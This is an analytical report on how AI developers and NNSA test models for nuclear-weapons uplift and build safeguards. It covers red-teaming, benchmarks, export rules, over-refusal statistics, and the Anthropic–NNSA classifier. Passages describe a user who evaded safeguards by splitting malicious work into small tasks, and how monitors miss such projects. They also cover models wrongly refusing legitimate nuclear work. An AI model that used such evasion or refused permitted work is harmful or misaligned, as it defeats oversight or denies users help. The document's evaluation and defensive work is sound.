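In the first, nine experts with experience in industry and government questioned a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI taught them its four risk levels and checked their understanding with a 20-question quiz. The experts held 42 conversations with the model about developing nuclear or radiological weapons. The final ratings were Low for 32 conversations and Medium for ten. The experts had at first rated four of these High, but further reviewers downgraded all four. The version with safeguards refused every prompt rated Medium or High, so OpenAI rated its risk Low.

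The review was biased towards lower ratings. Further experts checked only conversations that the first expert had rated High or above, so they could correct an overestimate, but nobody was assigned to catch a conversation wrongly rated Low. Any expert who had worked in the weapons programme was still bound to secrecy and so could not use classified knowledge to grade an answer.

The other two tests used multiple-choice questions. One set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing subjects relevant to nonproliferation. The other has 87 harder questions that require expert knowledge, connections between fields or further calculation. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both sets. The questions are not online, so models can't have learned the answers from the web, but both sets depend heavily on one person's view of what matters.

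OpenAI used the same questions in its system card for deep research and, two days later, in its *GPT-4.5 system card*. Neither card reports expert conversations on nuclear or radiological weapons.

| Model | Date of card | 222 general questions | 87 expert questions | Expert conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 20 points above GPT-4o | 70% | 42 |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 77% | 74% | None reported |
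| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About the same as o3-mini | 9 points above GPT-4o | None reported |

On the expert questions, o1 and deep research differed by about three correct answers. With only 87 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test can't reliably show which of the two is more accurate.

A score of 74% on questions about weapons is also less alarming than it sounds. Most of the topics in the expert set are radiological, and only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are specifically about nuclear explosives. The cards don't report how human experts did on either set or what score would have worried OpenAI. The versions of o1 with and without safeguards scored similarly on the expert questions, so the safeguards did not stop the model from picking the right option. These scores don't show how the model would have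 responded to someone who asked for help.

OpenAI concluded each time that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It said its assessment was limited because it had no classified information, and that a full assessment would require the Energy Department's involvement. In the February cards, OpenAI also cited the difficulty of getting fissile material, which supports its conclusion about nuclear weapons much more than its conclusion about radiological devices.

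These results date from December 2024 to February 2025, before OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to its research categories. They are weak evidence about current models. Anthropic relied on NNSA for such tests instead, and Amazon hired a contractor.

### Why WMDP has no nuclear questions

The introduction to WMDP, a public benchmark, mentions official concern about nuclear and radiological weapons, but the benchmark's 4,157 questions cover only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI gives a total of 3,668, so the benchmark seems to exist in more than one version.

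Li and colleagues don't explain the omission, but their method suggests a reason. They wanted questions that were close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous themselves, so they asked about its precursors, neighbouring subjects and components. Experts flagged anything sensitive, and the team removed it. Two additional experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was sensitive. Lawyers then checked that publication complied with export control rules.

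That process would be hard to copy for nuclear weapons. An uncleared expert can't reliably tell which questions touch on secrets, and if a cleared expert removed a question because it was classified, she would confirm to the rest of the team that it was. The lawyers would also have to consider the born-secret rule.

Developers who rely on WMDP therefore learn nothing about nuclear risk, and only part of what they need to know about the risks it does cover. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the benchmark's 408 chemistry questions but warns that multiple-choice questions don't directly measure the ability to make or use a chemical weapon. They also don't show whether a model would help someone in conversation. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative than a high one, because a model that does badly probably lacks the necessary knowledge, while a model that does well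 may still be unable to combine what it knows.

### Proxy questions, summaries and outside reviewers

The government could give companies unclassified questions that it had checked against classified ones. WMDP includes a small trial of this idea. While preparing the benchmark, Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them private. They tested two models on both the public and private questions, before and after unlearning. Each model scored about the same on the two sets, and unlearning lowered both scores.

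The unlearning makes this result more convincing. Stronger models do better on almost every test, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the subjects have little in common. But unlearning removed mainly biological knowledge and left general ability almost unchanged, so the public questions probably measured much the same knowledge as the private ones. Still, the trial had only two models, and the private questions came from the same project as the public ones.

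NNSA could repeat the trial with open-weight models on a classified computer. If models' scores on a set of unclassified questions correlated with their scores on a classified set, NNSA could release the unclassified questions to companies. It would have to replace those questions once developers began training on them. The correlation might also fail for secret subjects, where it matters most, because a model can learn public subjects from its training data but would have to work out the secret ones for itself.

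Another option is a releasable summary that gives NNSA's overall judgement and briefly describes the method. This would protect the questions and answers, but the public couldn't check the judgement. Also, if NNSA published reassuring summaries for three models and nothing for a fourth, people would infer that the fourth had raised concerns. To avoid revealing results this way, NNSA would have to publish something about all the models it tested or none of them.

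Outside reviewers with clearances could check the questions, repeat some of the grading and say publicly whether they agreed. That would catch mistakes that don't show in a summary. But the department would control their access, and most people qualified to review the work have worked in the weapons programme. Readers would still have to rely on someone's word, but they would have a second opinion.

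### Secure enclaves and hashed answers

A secure hardware enclave is a protected area of a computer processor. It keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and it can produce a signed record of which program ran. A company could load its model's weights, NNSA could load its questions and answers, and the program could release only a score, so neither side would see the other's secrets.

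This would suit automated tests better than red-teaming, because an expert needs to read one answer before choosing the next question. Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, so security officials might refuse to put weapons information in an enclave outside a classified facility. An enclave also doesn't make a score any safer to publish.

Bricman's hashmarking protocol aims to let anyone score a model without access to the answers. It relies on a hash function, which turns text into a string of characters. Computing the string from the text is easy, but recovering the text from the string is practically impossible. The protocol has four steps:

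1. Several experts write questions and answers, hash the answers and send the results to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts send back their own hashed answers.
3. The auditor drops any question with too few answers or on which the experts disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers.

A developer can then put the questions to a model, hash its answers and see which ones match. The auditor never sees the answers in readable form.

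Each question needs one exact answer, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. The method therefore can't test explanations or plans, which are much of what makes a model useful. The answer must also be hard to guess. Bricman proposes a hash function so slow that an ordinary processor core can make only about one attempt per minute. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, one core could still try every possibility in under 17 hours. A good model could make the search faster by ranking the most likely answers first.

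The questions remain readable too, and could draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman cites evidence that some terrorists became interested in biological weapons only after their enemies repeatedly said how easy such weapons were to make. A developer could also lie about its score. Bricman suggests that a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a claim without disclosing the information behind it, might one day prevent this, but the tools were at an early stage when he wrote.

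A more basic objection for nuclear weapons is that a published hash would let anyone confirm a correct guess for as long as copies of the file existed. The Energy Department forbids its experts to give that kind of confirmation even once. Hashmarking might work for radiological questions that are sensitive but unclassified, but the department seems very unlikely to approve it for Restricted Data. Bricman proposed the method but did not report a trial.

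For now, unclassified proxy questions seem the most promising of these remedies. Companies could run them as often as they liked, and NNSA would have to disclose very little. Outside reviewers would complement the proxies well, because someone independent should check that they still match the classified questions.

### Can outsiders trust the results?

Critics of secret testing can object that the public shouldn't give much weight to NNSA's findings. When NNSA declares a model safe, the public can't tell whether the agency's experts asked good questions, and the department may want to keep using the model. The public also can't rule out that a finding of danger is exaggerated or politically motivated, particularly when the government is in a dispute with the developer.

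Companies' own statements are also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic has published figures for how well its nuclear classifier works and says that NNSA validated the test results, but it hasn't published the test prompts. OpenAI's conclusions are based on questions that only OpenAI and the people it chose have seen.

Secrecy can also leave honest mistakes in a test uncorrected. Public benchmarks have contained many such mistakes. OpenAI uses a checked subset of SWE-bench, a public programming benchmark, because the original sometimes marked correct solutions wrong. OpenAI could find and fix those errors because it had access to the test. If a classified nuclear test contained a similar error, only the few people cleared to see it could notice.

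Defenders of secrecy reply that disclosure would cause the harm that the tests are meant to prevent. NNSA would have to publish dangerous help to show that a model gave it, and might have to explain what a correct answer looks like to show that the model failed. Officials also cannot withdraw a disclosure that turns out to be a mistake.

This is a good reason to keep the classified questions, answers and detailed scores secret, but not to withhold everything. NNSA could publish which models it has tested, when it tested them, and whether each test finished before the model's release. It could also disclose how many hours its experts spent on each model and whether anyone from outside the department reviewed the work. If it did this for every model, whatever the result, an adversary would learn almost nothing about weapons or about which model to use. The public could at least see whether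 the testing was frequent, timely and independently checked.

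## Telling weapons-related questions from civilian nuclear questions

The developer still has to decide which nuclear questions a model should answer, whatever NNSA learns from testing it. The model should refuse questions whose answers may help a weapons programme, but not so many that it is no use to reactor engineers or hospital physicists.

Weapons-related questions are hard to tell from civilian ones because civilian and military nuclear work share materials and technology. Reactors and weapons both split uranium or plutonium atoms. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and an ordinary power reactor makes plutonium as it runs. Some medical work overlaps too, since producers can extract the medical isotope molybdenum-99 from enriched uranium that has spent time in a reactor.

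People who work to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons also need to know about them. An inspector checking that a country has not diverted its uranium has to think about how someone might divert it. Inspectors call their checks "safeguards", the same word AI companies use for the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

### Topic, detail, purpose and help

A developer could judge a question by its topic, level of detail, or apparent purpose, or by how much practical help an answer would give.

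A question's topic is the easiest feature to check, because a simple program can look for words such as "warhead". But a filter based only on topic would stop people from discussing the news, and it would miss a weapons engineer who asked about accounting or project schedules.

The level of detail requested seems like a better guide, though an imperfect one. Most curious people want a general answer and people who build things need an exact one, but hospital staff and reactor operators also need exact figures, often to keep people safe. A short answer can also be dangerous, because a simple "no" from a reliable source could keep a weapons team from spending a year on an approach that can't work.

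Most people would probably separate weapons questions from civilian ones by their purpose. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), a set of shared tasks for testing computer models of fission and fusion, describes its data as benign because the reactor concepts were "specifically designed for energy production only". Purpose is a sensible test for a dataset about power reactors, but it works less well for a conversation, because the user decides what to do with the answer and can lie about their plans. A government may also start with a civilian purpose and change it ten years later.

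The most relevant criterion is uplift, meaning how much an answer would help someone make a weapon, but a developer often can't judge this without classified knowledge. Uplift also depends on the user, because an answer that is useless to an experienced physicist might be valuable to a beginner.

### Eight types of request

The table shows what a reviewer would decide using only one criterion. A request fails the topic criterion if it concerns nuclear weapons or producing materials for them.

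| Request | Topic | Level of detail | Apparent purpose | Practical help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's reactor coursework | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Hospital physicist's shielding calculation | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Engineer's draft of a reactor licence application | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Journalist's question about enrichment levels in the news | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow |
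| Historian's question about the Manhattan Project | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Novelist's question for a thriller | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Treaty verification analyst's technical question | Block | Block | Allow | Unclear without a cleared expert |
| Innocent questions that together form a project | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow each one, but perhaps not the whole |

Blocking requests by topic alone wrongly blocks four of the first seven, and blocking by level of detail alone also wrongly blocks four. If the developer blocked only requests that failed on both, the treaty analyst would be the only one of the seven wrongly blocked. Hers is the hardest case because she may want to know how an inspector could confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design, and a useful answer has to come close to revealing the design.

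A novelist's request is easier to handle than it seems, because her plot has to be plausible but not correct. A model can give her atmosphere, characters and invented technical detail. If she insists on real detail, she is asking for something her readers could not check.

Judging by purpose gives the right answer for the first seven people in the table, but only on the assumption that they are honest. Anyone can claim to be a student or a novelist.

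Suppose a user asks 40 questions over three months, each with an obvious civilian use, and the answers add up to most of a plan for producing weapon material. A reviewer who saw one question at a time would have no reason to stop any of them. Reviewing the whole history would reveal the pattern, but it will also cause some false alarms, because a doctoral thesis also consists of many related questions that form a project. Reviewing conversations together can also correct false alarms. Anthropic's nuclear classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, but another of the company's tools, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussion of the news.

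### Export controls on nuclear assistance

NNSA already administers rules that treat some unclassified nuclear knowledge differently from the rest. Part 810 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) governs when people under US jurisdiction may help foreigners with nuclear technology, and applications for permission go to NNSA.

The first criterion in the Part 810 rule is topic. The rule covers enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing, heavy water and the central parts of a reactor, among other things. It leaves out uranium mining and most fusion research. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rule covers the equipment that controls power in a reactor's core but not the plant's diesel generators.

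The rules also depend on which country gets the help. An American company can share ordinary reactor technology with a company in France under a general authorisation, but usually needs the Energy Secretary's specific permission to share it with one in India. The list of approved countries changes, and the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore. For the most sensitive subjects, such as enrichment and reprocessing, a company needs specific permission whatever the country.

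Purpose also matters, because no permission under Part 810 covers help that the provider knows, or has reason to know, is for a nuclear explosive. Before granting specific permission, the Secretary must consider how significant the technology is "relative to the existing nuclear capabilities of the country" and whether comparable help is available elsewhere. This review resembles a test of uplift, but for countries instead of individuals.

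Part 810 therefore uses three of the four criteria and adds the recipient's nationality. Officials have time to apply these criteria, and normally take up to 30 days just to advise a company on whether the rule applies. A chatbot has to answer within seconds and usually doesn't know the user's nationality.

Part 810 does not apply to publicly available information, but the department warns that it may apply to an analysis of public information if the analysis itself is not public. A chatbot's answer to a new question is often such an analysis, so training a model on public text does not necessarily exempt its answers. The rule's definition of assistance also includes instruction and consulting. Read literally, the rule could cover an American chatbot that helps a foreign engineer design a reactor core. However, the department gave its warning in an answer about seminars for foreign customers,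 so it is unclear whether officials would interpret the rule that broadly.

The exemption for research also depends on whether the results can be published rather than on how dangerous they are. According to the Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016), university research for a company is exempt if the university can publish all the results. If the company can remove its trade secrets before publication, the same research is subject to Part 810.

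### Secret information and harmful information

The law on Restricted Data uses a different distinction. Under the Department of Energy's classification rule, officials presume that the properties of plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure are unclassified, but that a material's properties in the conditions of a nuclear explosion are Restricted Data if the information is mainly useful for weapons. The rule also forbids officials to classify information that concerns only public or worker health and safety, which should cover most of what a hospital physicist needs.

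A model that blocks only classified information could still give out dangerous information, because some of it is unclassified. Reprocessing, for example, separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Officials presume that the technology is unclassified unless it reveals secret production rates or inventories, but Part 810 requires specific permission to share it with any foreign country, because a government that wanted a bomb could use it.

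Some secrets would hardly help anyone build a weapon. Officials presume that the locations of deployed US weapons and the special features of naval reactors are Restricted Data. The government has good reasons to protect both, but a model that leaked them would pose a different kind of problem from one that gave engineering advice to a state.

The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* describes a law that lets the Secretary restrict some unclassified information about atomic energy defence programmes. The law covers facility designs, security measures and weapons information that was once Restricted Data, so declassifying a document does not always mean that anyone may distribute it.

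The published presumptions may not last either. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) gives some regulations an expiry date, including the classification rule but not Part 810. The department can extend that date by up to five years at a time. The change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless significant objections led the department to withdraw it. If the classification rule expired, Restricted Data would still exist because Congress defined it in the Atomic Energy Act, but developers would lose the most convenient public guide to which subjects are safe.

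### What the usage policies forbid

AI companies' rules for users distinguish between uses mainly by purpose. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes an April 2026 version that forbids users to "synthesize, or otherwise develop" nuclear or radiological weapons "or their precursors". It also forbids them to get around controls on acquiring weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

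Under these rules, people may ask about nuclear weapons as long as they are not trying to make, get or use one, so the student, the journalist and the novelist all comply. But the word "precursors" is hard to apply to nuclear material, because low-enriched uranium is both reactor fuel and a possible starting point for weapon material. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to ban work on reactor fuel, but the clause doesn't explicitly allow it.

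If the treaty analyst works for a government, she might need OpenAI's permission to use its services for her work, even though her job is to help prevent the spread of weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *Usage policies*, OpenAI's 2025 policy requires the company's approval before anyone uses its services for national security or intelligence purposes.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have new versions of their usage policies due in November 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* reports that Anthropic's new version, effective 12 November, adds provisions on weapons development and clarifies that no industry is excluded as such. In its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, OpenAI promises to maximise "helpfulness and freedom" while ensuring safety.

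Anthropic also assesses nuclear risk outside its usage policy. In 2026 it left nuclear weapons out of its scaling policy's thresholds, but its *Voluntary commitments* states that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers nuclear and radiological threats.

A usage policy gives a company grounds to close an account, but the company still needs a way for its software to identify users who break the rules.

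### Where a safeguard can act

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it can use | Main cost to civilian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Before training | The topic and detail of documents | Weaker knowledge of related science |
| Training the model to refuse | During a conversation | The conversation so far | Refusals and vague answers |
| Classifying inputs and outputs | Before or after an answer | The text of questions and answers | Interrupted work or extra monitoring |
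| Reviewing accounts | After several conversations | A user's wider history | Less privacy and possible loss of the account |
| Verifying professionals | Before they get wider access | Identity, employer and job | Paperwork, delay and exclusion |

Removing documents from the training data is the least selective of these methods, because the developer can't make an exception for users such as reactor engineers. It might also damage the model's knowledge of harmless related subjects, as unlearning, a related method, did with introductory virology in the biology experiment. Removal is especially useful for open-weight models, because users can run them without the developer's filters or account checks. But a capable model might still work out some of what the developer removed.

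A model trained to refuse can take context into account. For example, it can explain a textbook calculation to a student and decline a later request in the same conversation. It can also give part of an answer, which is often all the user needs. But it has to rely on what users say about themselves, so the developer must choose between trusting users who lie and doubting users who are honest.

A separate classifier is easier to update because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. The developer can also choose whether a flag blocks the answer or only alerts a reviewer. Blocking costs the user time immediately. An honest user may never notice a review, but someone may read a conversation that she thought was private. For nuclear questions, review seems the better default when the evidence is weak, because most weapons work takes years and detecting it a day late would rarely matter.

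Reviewing accounts is the best way to catch a weapons project spread over many innocent-looking questions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated detection and says the company acts, including by revoking access, when it detects that someone may be planning violence. A mistaken ban could be much worse than a refused question for a nuclear engineer who keeps all her work on one service. She should at least be able to appeal to someone who understands her field.

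Verified access would help the people who most often need sensitive detail. Anthropic's November policy adds a Cyber Verification Program for research that could serve either attackers or defenders, and a company could set up a similar program for nuclear work. One model is Part 810, which generally authorises foreign employees at licensed American nuclear plants to receive controlled technology if they have passed the plant's access checks and signed a confidentiality agreement.

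Verification favours people at large institutions. A student, a freelance journalist or an engineer at a small company abroad may have nobody to vouch for them. Paperwork also costs money. The Department of Energy says small businesses reported needing up to 40 hours of legal help for their first Part 810 request. A verified person can still misuse the access, so the AI company would have to keep some monitoring.

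### How often models refuse legitimate questions

AI companies now compete on how rarely their models refuse harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that their claims about refusals in scientific work rest on "no shared evidence base". The paper tests 19 models from the United States, Europe and Asia on prompts built from public biology databases, some about ordinary targets for human medicines and others about pathogens.

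They also wanted to know whether a refusal rate is enough to describe a model's safety. One of their measures is Youden's J, a standard statistic for how well a test separates two groups. Applied to refusals, it is:

J = share of hazardous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Suppose a test has equal numbers of hazardous and harmless requests. One model refuses half of each, so its overall refusal rate is 50% and its J is 0. A second model refuses half of the hazardous requests and none of the harmless ones, so its refusal rate is 25% and its J is 0.5. Judged by refusal rate, the first model would seem more cautious, although both refuse the same number of hazardous requests.

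*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) reports how often filters wrongly flagged harmless requests, though the requests were plain-language commands to industrial machines instead of science questions. Granite Guardian flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands (53%), while Llama Guard 3 flagged two (4%). With so few commands, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 66% for Granite Guardian and from 1% to 14% for Llama Guard 3.

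Llama Guard had a low error rate, but it also missed all 28 commands in a group involving interlocks, which are mechanisms that block an action while conditions are unsafe. Granite Guardian flagged 12 of the 28, or 43%. Since it also flagged 53% of the harmless commands, its J for this group was about −0.1, slightly worse than flagging at random.

Whether such a command is dangerous depends on what the machine is doing at the time. The researchers did not give the filters that information, so neither filter was necessarily badly made. Nuclear filters often have a similar problem, because the danger of an answer may depend on who the user is and what materials they have.

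There is much less evidence on nuclear questions. In 2025 Anthropic warned that an overcautious system might refuse nuclear engineering coursework, but it did not report how often this happened. The conversations about the Middle East were wrongly flagged, but Anthropic did not say how many there were, and a flagged conversation is not the same as a refused one. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) measures how well language models know the subject, not how often they refuse questions about it. A low score could come from ignorance or from refusals, unless the graders counted the two separately.

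This gap would be fairly easy to fill. Most nuclear testing of AI models is hard because the correct answers are secret, but a grader needs no security clearance to see that a model has refused a question from an undergraduate textbook. Testers could measure how often each major model refuses civilian users by asking it a few hundred questions from reactor courses, hospital safety manuals and declassified history.

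### AI in reactor licensing

The Energy Department has its own reason to care about telling weapons-related questions from civilian ones, because it wants the nuclear industry to use more AI. In March 2026 it announced the results of an experiment in using AI to draft a licence application. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that the software turned a safety analysis into a 208-page document in one day, a task that usually takes a team four to six weeks.

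According to the Department of Energy's account of its own project, *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* (Smith, 2026), the reactor was a high-temperature gas-cooled design and the tool was Gordian, made by the company Everstar and built on Microsoft's cloud. The draft was incomplete, and Gordian identified information that a full application would still need. The department and its partners planned to compare Gordian's documents with the NRC's standards. The saving of several weeks therefore applies to drafting, and experts still have to check the result.

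More work on civilian nuclear uses of AI is coming. The department's Genesis Mission has 26 challenges for research teams, and more than a third concern the nuclear industry. Outside the department, *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes a small language model that proposes control actions for a reactor. The researchers trained it on synthetic data and tested it in a simulator.

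Even a low rate of wrongful refusal can be a nuisance in long tasks. If a drafting job takes 30 separate requests and a filter wrongly refuses 4% of them, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.96^30, or about 71%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 3%. The 4% is only illustrative, since it comes from Llama Guard's result on industrial commands. In practice, refusals would probably cluster around a few sensitive subjects, which come up often in licensing because a safety analysis largely describes what could go wrong.

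A specialised tool could avoid some of this. Its maker sells to nuclear companies and can check who they are, so it can allow more technical detail than a public chatbot does. If the tool relies on another company's general model, though, that company's filters may still apply. The tool should then report every refusal. Otherwise, an engineer could mistake a blocked passage for a gap in her own safety analysis and spend days looking for data she had already supplied.

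## The nuclear classifier built by NNSA and Anthropic

NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier to detect weapons projects from the text of conversations with Claude. It labels conversations "concerning" or "benign", and Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025.

NNSA has published no figures from its own tests of AI models, so outsiders can examine only the figures Anthropic reported for the classifier. Those figures come from what the company called preliminary testing, and nobody outside the partnership appears to have repeated the test.

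### From red-teaming to a list of indicators

After a year of red-teaming Claude, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than energy, medicine or policy.

Marina Favaro of Anthropic told Wired that the list is controlled but not classified, which means that the company's engineers can work with it and other companies could too. Wired published her account in October 2025 in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon. Will It Work?*

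A list that NNSA can share has to leave out some indicators, because describing a question that is alarming only for a secret reason would reveal the secret. NNSA could keep the secret by flagging a whole subject instead of the one step that matters, but the classifier would then also flag people with an ordinary interest in the subject. The list is therefore likely to be weakest on questions that only a weapons designer would find suspicious. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published the list, which is sensible because people could use it to learn what to avoid typing.

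### How the two sides built and checked it

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a working classifier. The company hasn't said whether they trained a new model on examples or gave an existing one the list as instructions. They then improved it in a loop:

1. NNSA supplied some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used the examples to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
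3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and commented.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 synthetic prompts. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had generated them, rather than taking them from users' conversations, to protect privacy.

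Synthetic prompts also meant that Anthropic disclosed nothing about its users and NNSA disclosed only the examples it had chosen to release. Testing the classifier on real conversations, with experts marking its mistakes, would have required Anthropic to give its users' conversations to a national security agency. NNSA would have had to supply realistic questions from weapons work, which can be classified. Synthetic prompts are easier to label, too. Someone who writes a prompt as a student's homework question knows that it is benign, whereas experts might disagree about a real conversation.

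The classifier and the synthetic prompts used to test it were both based on NNSA's list of signs of a weapons project. If the list omits a sign, the classifier won't look for it and the prompts probably won't include it, so the test won't reveal the omission. The test mainly measured how faithfully the classifier applies the list, and is much weaker evidence of whether the list covers what people working on a real weapons project would ask.

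Repeated testing and adjustment could also have inflated the classifier's score. When a developer retests on the same prompts after each adjustment, part of the improvement comes from fitting the classifier to those prompts. Developers usually keep a fresh set for the final test, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. Axios reports that the company used the synthetic prompts for training as well as testing. Anthropic's own account mentions only testing, so Axios may have worded this loosely, but if its report is right, the published figures probably overstate the classifier's performance.

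### What the August 2025 figures imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, had no false positives, and labeled 96.2% of queries correctly.

The company did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but the percentages give it away. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, the overall error rate is the miss rate multiplied by the share of prompts that were concerning:

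3.8% = 5.2% × share concerning

The share of concerning prompts is therefore 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%. In a test of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been concerning and 80 benign. The published percentages are also consistent with FedScoop's figure of "more than 300" prompts. For example, 231 concerning prompts with 12 misses and 84 benign prompts with no errors would give all three percentages.

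Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *r* of harmless conversations, the chance that it flags none of 80 is (1 − *r*)^80, which is 5% when *r* is about 3.7%. At 95% confidence, the test is therefore compatible with any false positive rate from zero to about 3.7%. A classifier with a true rate of 1% would flag none of the 80 prompts about 45% of the time.

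Anthropic wrote that the results suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty prompts are too few to support that conclusion, and the same blog post describes harmless conversations that the classifier flagged.

The detection rate is somewhat more certain because it is based on more prompts. The classifier missed 12 of 231, so its true detection rate on prompts of this kind is probably between 91% and 97%. This range assumes the prompts are independent, but they were generated from a limited set of NNSA examples and probably resemble one another, so the test may contain fewer than 231 distinct ideas.

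The 96% accuracy figure, which most news coverage led with, is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. A program that labelled every prompt in this test "concerning" would have scored 73%. If only one real conversation in 1,000 were concerning, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

The two kinds of error are also easy to confuse. Axios first described the 5.2% as benign conversations mislabelled as harmful, then corrected its article to say they were harmful conversations that the classifier had let through. If the first version had been right, the classifier would have been close to unusable.

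### When nearly every conversation is harmless

In the test, concerning prompts outnumbered benign ones by almost three to one. In real traffic it is the other way round, by an enormous margin, because students, reporters and engineers ask about nuclear matters all the time and very few people are trying to build a bomb. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on this:

share of flags that are right = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

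Here *b* is the share of conversations that are concerning, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 Claude conversations about nuclear subjects, ten of them concerning, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the concerning ones at a detection rate of 94.8%. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Concerning conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
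|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 or 10 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 or 10 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 370 | 9 or 10 | 2.5% |

Anthropic's test results are consistent with all three rates. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without an error. A test of that size would not be very expensive, because anyone can collect benign questions from reactor courses and hospital manuals without a security clearance.

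Making the classifier more sensitive would not help, because catching all ten concerning conversations instead of 94.8% of them would mean catching only about half a conversation more on average. Each extra percentage point of false positives would add 100 false alarms.

At a false positive rate of 1%, a company that closed every flagged account would close about ten innocent people's accounts for each suspicious one, so a second review is necessary. Suppose that review clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true flags. The 100 false alarms fall to five and about nine true flags remain, so nearly two-thirds of the remaining flags are correct. The detection rate falls slightly, from 94.8% to about 90%.

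People could review the flags at these volumes, since a specialist who spent ten minutes on each would need about 18 hours for 110 flags. But few companies employ anyone who could judge a hard case, and an uncleared reviewer would have no better guide than NNSA's list.

### What happened on real traffic

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already using it to monitor an undisclosed percentage of Claude traffic as an "experimental addition" to its safeguards. Anthropic reported that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones but that the classifier still performed well.

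That judgement came without a detection rate or a false positive rate. The false positive rate would be fairly easy to estimate by reading a sample of the flagged conversations. The detection rate is much harder to estimate because the conversations the classifier missed are among millions that nobody has read.

The Middle East conversations that the classifier wrongly flagged were presumably about the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A surge of interest in the news can raise the false positive rate, because people discuss enrichment and warheads in terms that the test prompts may not have covered. It also increases the number of harmless conversations, so false alarms rise even if the rate stays the same. With ten times as many harmless conversations in the example above, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 1%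 of flags would be right.

Anthropic calls the tool that corrected these mistakes hierarchical summarization. It summarizes individual conversations and then analyzes the summaries as a group. A question about how close a country is to having a nuclear bomb might look suspicious by itself, but if fifty such questions come in the same week and all mention the same air strike, they are obviously about the news.

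Summarization can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a conversation that the classifier never flagged. People who want forbidden help often break the work into smaller tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on misuse of Claude, describes an Iranian user who was building malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's direct, plainly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user split the job into small, ordinary-looking tasks. A nuclear engineer hiding their purpose could do the same, and if none of the tasks matched an indicator, the classifier would not flag the conversation for summarization.

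The one success that Anthropic described in detail involved some of its own red-teamers, who were running routine attacks on Claude and didn't know that the nuclear classifier was active. It flagged their deliberately concerning prompts. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, since the red-teamers could not have tuned their prompts to the classifier, even by accident. But they weren't trying to evade it either. Anthropic didn't say how many prompts they wrote or whether the classifier missed any, and it gave no example of the classifier catching a real user's weapons-related conversation.

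### Monitoring or blocking

Accounts differ on what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. In *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, Salem (2025) wrote that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations. Anthropic's own post describes identifying and monitoring them but doesn't mention blocking.

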